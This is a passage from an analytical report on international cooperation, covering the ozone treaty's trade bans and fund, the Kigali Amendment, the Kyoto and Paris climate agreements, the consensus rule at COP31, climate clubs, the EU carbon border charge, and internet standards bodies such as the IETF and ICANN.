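Few environmental treaties since have used trade in this way. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization, which began work in 1995.

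Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay every deadline by ten years. Together with the trade bans, this delay made membership attractive even to governments unconcerned about ozone, because members could keep buying CFCs from the big producers for another decade, while those producers could not sell to non-members.

But the allowance was risky for the ozone layer. China had about 1.1 billion people, so at 0.3 kilograms each it could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. The trade bans also threatened China and India less, because their home markets were large enough to support their own producers. Both stayed out at first and asked for help with the cost of switching.

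In London in 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It had $160 million for its first three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund pays the extra cost of switching, so if converting a factory costs $5 million and the new process saves $1 million in running costs, the Fund pays $4 million. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and any vote needs a majority in each group, so donors can't set the terms alone. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties offering this kind of assistance had many more members.

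Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking each state to ratify again. They try to reach consensus first, and so far they always have. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change, called an adjustment, binds every member six months after official notice.

The adjustment procedure could deter a cautious government, because joining means accepting limits that haven't been set yet. But a member that dislikes an adjustment must either accept the new limit or leave the treaty and lose both trade and aid. No member has left. New chemicals still require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, although the trade bans eventually apply to those that don't.

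Trade restrictions and aid also helped deal with members that fell behind. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors made aid conditional on a plan to end production. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000.

### The state of the ozone layer

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances over Antarctica has declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

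The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if governments keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). US government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

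The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the greatest loss of ozone was more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole reached 10.5 million square miles and was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

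The treaty's limits exempt ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because only 0.5 percent was assumed to leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that leaks from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

The treaty also has no inspectors like the IAEA's, and members report their own production and trade. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, but couldn't agree on how to run them.

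### How much the treaty's design contributed

In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The treaty deserves only part of the credit for avoiding this loss, because some governments would have cut CFCs without it.

The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, is the clearest example of a country that stood to gain from cutting them even if no other country did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Barrett's example of free riding, in which a state that acts alone loses more than it gains, therefore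 doesn't describe the United States on this issue.

Some economists doubt that the treaty changed much even for other early members. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), noted that many countries reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any cuts. They suggested that the treaty may have been largely symbolic. Downs and colleagues raise the same objection about treaties in general. But companies and governments may have cut emissions early because they knew the limits were coming.

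The treaty also succeeded because industry could replace CFCs, though this was partly a result of the treaty itself. Chemical companies knew of possible substitutes in 1987 but weren't making them in quantity, since they cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody had to buy them. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had dropped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Once governments had agreed on limits, companies could expect a market for the substitutes.

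The economic explanation is weaker for developing countries. Ozone loss is smallest near the equator, and poorer governments had more urgent uses for their money. China and India joined only after the Fund existed. The timing doesn't prove that the Fund persuaded them, since substitutes were also getting cheaper, but both governments had said that money was the obstacle.

The treaty's design therefore probably mattered most after 1990, when it brought in countries whose growing use could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. Self-interest explains more about why the first members joined, especially the United States. Low costs helped in both cases. The Fund has needed only several billion dollars over more than three decades, and donors would find it much harder to pay for a switch that cost hundreds of times as much.

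### The replacement chemicals and the Kigali Amendment

Some of the HFCs that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so phasing them out has still reduced warming overall, but growing use of HFCs was eroding that gain.

Members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which took effect in 2019. Full implementation could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment extends the treaty's use of unequal deadlines by setting two schedules for developing countries.

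| Countries | First limit on HFCs | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 10 percent cut in 2019 | 85 percent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 80 percent by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85 percent by 2047 |

The last group includes very hot countries where demand for air conditioning is growing fast.

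By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The 22 that had not include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Ukraine. Members will not ban trade in HFCs with these states until 2033, so most governments ratified long before a ban could hurt them. They may have anticipated the ban, but aid and commercial interest also played a part. The United States Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, and American companies that make the next generation of refrigerants supported it.

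The amendment also has a measurement problem, because the emissions countries report for HFC-23 don't match atmospheric measurements. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant and one of the most potent gases the treaty covers. At the Kigali meeting, members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily, but they failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade.

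That meeting was mainly about money. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica reported during the talks. Members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). If the panel is right, the Fund will have little more than half of what developing countries need, even at the lower estimate. Those countries would then have less help with their HFC limits, and the 22 holdouts would have less reason to join before 2033.

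## Climate agreements: targets, pledges and clubs

Governments modelled the climate treaties on the ozone treaty but left out its trade bans, so a state could refuse numerical limits on emissions without penalty. Negotiators first tried binding targets for industrialised countries, and later voluntary pledges from every country. Economists have also proposed a club whose members put tariffs on goods from non-members, but governments have so far built only parts of it.

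### Binding targets for some countries

Bernauer and colleagues point out that the framework convention of 1992 required little of its members beyond reporting and review. Its members decide by consensus, although they never formally chose to. They were supposed to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, but oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia opposed the draft rule on voting. Members have since applied all the draft rules except that one.

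Governments also agreed in Berlin that the next treaty would put no new duties on developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 therefore set targets for only 38 industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The European Union promised to cut emissions by 8 percent, the United States by 7 percent, and Japan and Canada by 6 percent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Countries that cut more than required could sell the surplus as permits to countries that cut less.

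In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that left developing countries without emissions limits. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) attributes the domestic opposition to the exemption of China, India and other large developing countries.

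By May 2002 Kyoto had the 55 ratifications it needed to take effect. It also needed industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions, and that depended on a few large emitters:

| Country or group | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| The EU's 15 members at the time | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
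| Australia | 2.1% |
| All others | 8.4% |

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, the others accounted for 63.9 percent. Without Russia as well, they accounted for 46.5 percent, so the protocol could not have taken effect even if all of them had ratified. With Russia but without Australia, which refused to ratify until 2007, the total was 61.8 percent. This made Japan's ratification necessary too, because without it the total would have been 53.3 percent. Without Canada's, it would have been 58.5 percent, which was still enough.

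The Kyoto Protocol's threshold for entry into force let the last large emitters to ratify, including Russia and Japan, demand concessions. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, the other countries let Russia, Japan and Canada count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets, and Russia's allowance roughly doubled. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, which put the protocol over the threshold. It gave up very little by ratifying, because its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as Soviet industry collapsed, which left it with a large surplus of permits to sell.

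Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, and by 2009 its emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. Under the protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it as a penalty. But no country had to accept a target for the next period, and any member could leave on a year's notice. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended. Japan and Russia remained members but refused new targets. The remaining countries agreed on a second period in 2012, but the amendment that created it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

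### What Kyoto achieved

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 participating countries fully met their targets, and only nine had to buy permits to do so. Together they beat their targets by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but most of that surplus came from the economic collapse in Russia and eastern Europe. By the test that Downs and colleagues propose, much of this compliance is weak evidence that the protocol changed what countries did, because many members were below their limits before it began.

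Researchers disagree about whether, and by how much, the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, compared members with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no targets and concluded that members emitted about 7 percent less than they otherwise would have. Almer and Winkler (2017) used a related method in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* and found very little sign of an effect among the main emitters. The results depend on which countries are used for comparison, and few are suitable because almost every rich industrial country had a target.

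Some of the emissions that members cut may have moved abroad. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, also estimated that targets reduced emissions inside member countries by about 7 percent. But they found no reduction in members' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, because those imported emissions rose. If that is right, the targets shifted emissions to other countries without reducing the total. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets.

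### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover the United States and the large developing countries. China and India would not accept binding targets, and the United States would not accept them unless China did. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short text in which each country would list its own target.

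At the final session Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected, some to the accord's substance and some to being presented with a deal made by a few other countries. The conference could therefore only "take note" of it. Within months, countries responsible for most of the world's emissions had submitted pledges under the accord, and a year later in Cancún the members adopted much of its content. Bolivia objected again, but the Mexican chair ruled that one country's objection did not prevent consensus. A single state's power to block a decision under the consensus rule has therefore depended partly on who is chairing.

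The Paris Agreement of 2015 made pledge and review permanent. Every member must submit a target every five years, and each new one should be more ambitious than the last. Members report their emissions under common rules and review their collective progress every five years. They have no legal duty to meet their targets. A committee can advise a country that falls behind on its reporting but can't punish it.

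This design let the United States join without a Senate vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that President Obama did not consider Paris a treaty needing the Senate's approval because it imposed no binding obligations on the country. Obama's government could also rely on the 1992 convention, which Paris elaborated on and which the Senate had approved by 92 votes to 0. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, which would have created a legal duty. The French hosts changed the word to "should" and read out the change in the hall among corrections of typing errors. They then declared the agreement adopted before Nicaragua, which had objections, could speak.

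Cihon and colleagues treat Paris as a clear case of negotiators giving up depth for breadth, because they weakened the rules for everyone to bring in the United States. That is partly right, but China and India had refused binding targets at Copenhagen, so an agreement without the United States would probably not have been much stricter unless it had also left out those two countries. Paris, like Kyoto, required 55 states to join before it took effect, but they had to account for 55 percent of the whole world's emissions. It met that threshold in less than ten months, while Kyoto had needed nearly seven years.

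### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with policies every year. Its 2026 assessment, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The table shows how much members' pledges would cut emissions from that total, and how large a cut would limit the overshoot of 1.5°C to the lowest level UNEP still considers possible.

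| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if countries fully implement their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut needed for the lowest overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Their pledges for 2035 amount to between a quarter and a third of what is needed. UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.1°C if they also meet their separate promises to reach net-zero emissions.

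Members also submitted many of their latest targets late, although submitting targets is one of the few things the agreement requires. By the end of September 2025, only 60 members, responsible for 63 percent of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 (Down To Earth, *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*, 2025). Several countries had still not submitted theirs by that year's conference (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025).

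The case for the Paris Agreement rests on what would have happened without it. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credits it with helping to lower projected warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. The lower figure assumes that governments keep their promises, and nobody can be sure the higher one was ever likely. A more useful comparison is UNEP's 2023 calculation that the policies in place when the agreement was adopted would have raised emissions by 16 percent between 2015 and 2030, whereas the policies of 2023 would raise them by 3 percent. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper. Government support helped lower these prices, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to Paris.

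Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of review alone in a laboratory game in their 2016 paper *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of players set a common target, pledged contributions and then decided how much to pay. Some groups also reviewed each other's pledges. Review tended to raise targets and pledges more than it raised payments. Laboratory players don't face voters, courts or energy companies, so the result doesn't transfer directly to governments, but it is consistent with the gap between governments' pledges and their policies.

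That gap narrowed in the 2026 assessment because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculations. Without that change, there was little overall progress. The warming projection based on pledges rose to 2.6°C, from 2.3–2.5°C a year earlier. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

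### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined early the next year. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the notice recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Biden's government had promised to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). But American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

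Trump then gave notice of withdrawal from the framework convention itself, which no country had done before. The UN received the notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In late 2026 the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a member of the convention, though it sends no delegation and has stopped paying its contributions and reporting its emissions. It had normally paid about 22 percent of the core budget of the convention's secretariat. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the shortfall.

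Senate approval might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, though joining without the Senate made it easy for the next president to leave. The Senate unanimously approved the UN climate convention, and Trump is withdrawing from that on his own authority too. The US Constitution doesn't say whether leaving a treaty requires the Senate's consent, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the question. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator who helped write the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that, in the mainstream legal view, the president can withdraw alone.

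Senate approval may matter more for rejoining the convention than for leaving it. A country must belong to the convention to belong to the Paris Agreement. Some American law professors, including Jean Galbraith and Oona Hathaway, argue that a future president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote. Gerrard notes that no court has tested the idea. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, believes a new vote would be necessary, and so sees no way back. She also thinks the regime will survive, and that an American exit ten years earlier would have been a much more serious threat.

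### Antalya and the consensus rule

The 31st conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ran two days over time and ended without an overall agreement. Hindustan Times' *‘COP-llapse’ in Turkey* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen. The main dispute was whether the final text, the proposed Antalya Pact, should repeat a 2023 decision to move away from fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* identifies Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of such wording.

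The draft that the Turkish and Australian chairs finally presented did not mention fossil fuels and included a large role for carbon capture and storage. This time the countries that wanted more, including the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands, rejected the text, and the EU argued that consensus did not justify a weak outcome (Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Officials from the Turkish presidency gave a different account, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

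Members still adopted 46 decisions on narrower subjects, including carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They adopted none on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi (Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026)). Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that members also could not agree how to measure progress on their 2025 promise to triple adaptation funding for poorer countries.

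Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, complained afterwards that "you also need consensus to change consensus". This is true in practice, but the convention legally allows three quarters of the members present to adopt an amendment if all efforts at consensus have failed. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment that would allow votes as a last resort. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) recounts that members put it aside again on the first day in Antalya. Even if members adopted the amendment, three quarters of them would have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did.

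Panama asked for a path to decisions by simple majority, but voting might not have produced the result its supporters want. Only about 80 of the nearly 200 countries at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, 2025, *COP30 wrap*). A majority can also only adopt a text. Under the Paris Agreement each government sets its own target, so outvoting Saudi Arabia would not oblige it to produce less oil. Voting would, however, stop a few states from keeping a subject out of the text altogether.

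### Nordhaus's climate club

Under Kyoto, as Barrett's calculations predict, a small group of countries took on real duties while many free riders stayed outside. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a way to change the free riders' incentives. A group of countries would each agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods were made.

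Nordhaus calculated which of 15 world regions would gain by joining a climate club at various carbon prices and tariffs. With no tariff, no club was stable, and each region made only the small emissions cuts that served its own interest. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. At $50 the club needed a somewhat higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not keep it stable.

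Suppose that a carbon price of $25 costs a hypothetical country 1 unit of income a year. The cost rises roughly with the square of the price, because a higher price requires more emissions cuts and each additional cut is more expensive. The country would therefore lose about 4 units at $50 and about 16 at $100. Suppose also that if it stays out of a climate club, each percentage point of the club's tariff costs it 1 unit. It would join a $25 club with a 2 percent tariff or a $50 club with a 5 percent tariff, but it would stay out of a $100 club with a 10 percent tariff.

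The threat is also easier to believe than most threats to withhold trade, because the members of Nordhaus's club come out slightly ahead by imposing the tariff. When a large group of importers charges a small tariff, foreign sellers usually lower their prices to absorb some of it. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon used to make each product, partly because they are complicated and partly because they would be too weak, since most of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for homes.

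The most immediate objection is that the club's tariffs would probably conflict with trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to treat each other's goods equally. They may make exceptions to protect the environment, but that exception would be hard to apply to a tariff on shoes charged because the country that made them has no carbon price. Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change. Every member must accept a change to the equal-treatment rule, so the club would need the agreement of the countries it was meant to penalise.

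His model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford (2016) dropped that assumption in *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs*, where outsiders facing a tariff on the carbon in their goods could cut emissions, retaliate or do nothing. In their calculations, China and Russia chose to cut. But governments don't always respond to trade threats as they do in economic models, and opponents of climate policy can make such threats too. According to Carbon Brief, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions in 2025 against countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments delayed the plan.

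Many developing countries consider a common carbon price unfair. The United States has emitted nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide released since 1850, according to figures cited by AP. Under Nordhaus's basic rule, a poor country with almost no past emissions would face the same tariff as the United States if it refused to adopt the same carbon price. The club could exempt the poorest countries or pay them to join, as the ozone treaty's members did. Exempting the poorest would leave few emissions uncovered, but exempting India would leave out a large amount.

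### The EU's border charge and the voluntary coalitions

The EU's carbon border charge comes closest to a test of these ideas. European factories in heavy industry need permits for their emissions, and since January 2026 importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have been liable for a matching charge on the emissions from making those goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The charge rises gradually as the EU withdraws the free permits it has given European producers. For a foreign steelmaker whose emissions exactly match the EU's benchmark, the charge applies to 2.5 percent of emissions in 2026 and to all of them by 2034.

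The EU's carbon border charge is narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. Even a country that refuses every climate policy pays only on a few exports, according to their carbon content. The EU designed the charge to protect its own industry from competitors with no carbon price, so it gives other countries a modest reason to adopt one but no reason to cut emissions from cars or homes.

The EU's carbon border charge seems to have had some effect. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own permit system. China extended its system to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, though it had long planned to. A government that prices carbon at home keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU, which is reason enough to do it. But a permit system can start with a low price and generous limits, and Turkey's emissions rose by more in 2025 than any other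 country's except the United States, according to NDTV.

The charge has also caused the resentment that Nordhaus's critics expected. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) reports that India calls the charge a non-tariff barrier and that the Belém conference left the matter unresolved. In August 2025, under American pressure in a wider trade deal, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in how it applied the charge. Small outsiders mostly have to pay the charge because they lack the bargaining power of a large one like the United States.

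Other groups have avoided penalties. Germany promoted the Climate Club, which opened fully at the 2023 conference with 36 members. Despite the name, it has no common carbon price or tariff, and its members mainly discuss standards for cleaner heavy industry. Brazil launched a coalition on carbon markets at Belém with China, the EU and others. Its members intend to make their permit systems more compatible, starting with how they measure emissions. If they recognised each other's permits or exempted each other from border charges, they would gain a benefit that outsiders couldn't get. So far, they have committed to cooperate on technical questions.

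### Small groups or the UN

The political scientist David Victor argued for small groups before Nordhaus published his model. In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), he criticized the UN talks for focusing on emission targets, which governments can't reliably deliver because they control policies and not the whole economy. He also thought bargaining by consensus among nearly 200 governments would yield only what the least willing could accept. A dozen or so large emitters produce most emissions. Victor wanted the more willing ones to start by offering each other packages of policies, with each country's offer conditional on what the others did, and to admit more countries as the deal became valuable, as the world trade regime did.

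The members' willingness matters more than their number. The G20 countries produce about three quarters of global emissions, so a deal among them would cover most of the problem. But Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the EU all belong to the G20, and they would have much the same argument over fossil fuels there as in Antalya. An earlier small group, the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership of 2005, included China and India. Cihon and colleagues report a claim that it helped by getting around the deadlock in the UN, but its commitments were not binding, and it closed in 2011. Victor's proposal avoids this difficulty by choosing willing members, but it leaves out some of the largest emitters.

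Defenders of the UN process point out that it is the only forum where almost every country has an equal voice, including the small island states most at risk. Ani Dasgupta, who heads the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called Antalya a failure of political leadership, not of the Paris Agreement. He has a point, since no procedure can make Saudi Arabia want to stop selling oil. But the claim can't be tested if defenders blame governments for every failure and credit the agreement for every success. Stiell conceded that the system had fallen short in Antalya and wants outside advice on reforming it. Biniaz doubts members will give up consensus, and thinks agreement may become harder without the United States, which often acted as a broker.

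Some countries are already working outside the UN conferences, including through the Santa Marta initiative, which began after the Belém conference and brings together governments that want to phase out fossil fuels. Several observers expect more agreements of this kind. Such agreements need not compete with the UN talks. In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their climate targets together after months of private negotiation. Their agreement to move at the same time made it much easier for other countries to accept the Paris Agreement a year later. Ana Toni, who ran the Belém conference, says of what governments have already promised that "implementing it does not require consensus".

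## Internet governance: open standards and disputed treaties

Engineers write the standards that let the world's networks exchange data, and companies nearly everywhere follow them because they want to reach each other's customers. These standards don't need any government's consent, whereas climate negotiators need every government's consent to adopt a text, and a government that accepts the text can still miss its own target. Voluntary adoption has worked well for data formats and addresses, but it has not settled disputes over crime, surveillance and what people may read online, because governments want different things.

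### How engineers make a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal members. Anyone can join the mailing list of a working group, which deals with one technical problem. Anyone can also post an Internet-Draft, a proposed text that expires after six months unless somebody revises it. The group discusses and rewrites the draft until its chair judges that there is rough consensus. A steering group of senior engineers then invites objections from the whole IETF and decides whether to publish the result.

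Under rough consensus, nobody can block a text just by objecting, as they can under the consensus rule at climate conferences. The group has to consider each objection and have a good answer to it, but the objector doesn't have to accept the answer. Pete Resnick, who wrote the IETF's 2014 guidance on rough consensus, explained that it doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. If a hundred people support a draft and five oppose it, there may still be no rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody can explain away. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer, which gives a sense of the room without a count.

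In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up the engineers' approach as a belief in "rough consensus and running code". Under the IETF's rules, a proposal becomes a full Internet Standard only after at least two independent implementations work together and many networks have used it.

The revision of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites, shows how the IETF develops standards through debate and testing. In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the engineers to keep an older way of exchanging keys, which the banks used to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group refused, because the older method would let anyone who stole a key decrypt years of recorded messages. Browser makers then tested drafts on real connections and found that some failed because firewalls dropped messages in a format they didn't recognise. The engineers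 stopped most of the failures by making the format look more like the previous version. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after 28 drafts. Supporters of the banks' method took it to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a variant for use inside company networks.

Anyone may take part in the IETF, but doing so takes time, good English and usually an employer willing to pay. Most participants come from North America, Europe and East Asia, and few come from poorer countries. Many work for large technology companies.

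No one has to adopt an IETF standard. In the 1980s many governments backed a rival set of protocols called OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization developed through national delegations. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. But the internet's protocols already worked on thousands of networks, and buyers wanted to reach those networks. The requirement didn't make OSI the common standard, and the government dropped it in 1995.

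### Domain names by contract

Domain names need somebody to make sure that no two people own the same name, which a voluntary standard doesn't provide. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates names and numerical addresses, does this through a chain of contracts. It has an agreement with the company that runs each general ending, such as Verisign for .com. It also accredits registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, and requires them to include certain terms in their customers' contracts.

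One of those terms covers trademarks. If someone registers a famous brand's name in bad faith, the brand's owner can complain to an arbitration body such as WIPO. If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar must carry it out unless the registrant goes to court within ten business days. No treaty created this system, but it reaches buyers in nearly every country. ICANN, unlike the IETF, can withhold a benefit, because a registrar that ignores the rules can lose its accreditation and with it the right to sell names. ICANN has much less control over national endings such as .uk and .cn, because most of their managers have no comparable contract with it.

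The US government oversaw part of the domain name system until 2016. ICANN maintained the root zone, the master list of domain endings such as .com, under a contract with the Department of Commerce, which checked each change. Other governments objected to one country having this role, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 added to the pressure. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place.

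ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement for US government oversight. They set up an affiliate to run the root zone and gave bodies representing companies, users, technical groups and governments the power to reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Some Republican senators warned that authoritarian governments would gain control. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to intervene, and the US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

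Governments still have a mostly advisory role in ICANN, through a committee, and ICANN remains subject to American law. Its independence was tested in February 2022, when Ukraine asked it to revoke the .ru domain after Russia invaded. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 to build a national domain name system that could operate if the country were cut off from the global internet.

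Such a system could keep Russian sites reachable inside Russia. But computers in other countries don't consult a separate national list, so names that exist only on that list don't work abroad. A government that leaves the common root therefore cuts its own companies off from foreign customers, even if nobody punishes it.

### Standards that spread slowly

Networks adopt a standard quickly when they can't reach other networks without it, and slowly when they can manage without it or when most of the benefit goes to others.

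IPv6, the newer system of numerical internet addresses, is the best-known example of a standard that networks have been slow to adopt. The IETF published its first specification in 1995. The older system, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people, and its central pool ran out in February 2011. A device that uses only IPv6 can't talk directly to one that uses only IPv4, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep IPv4 running or translate between them. Competitors that stay on IPv4 can instead share one address among many customers.

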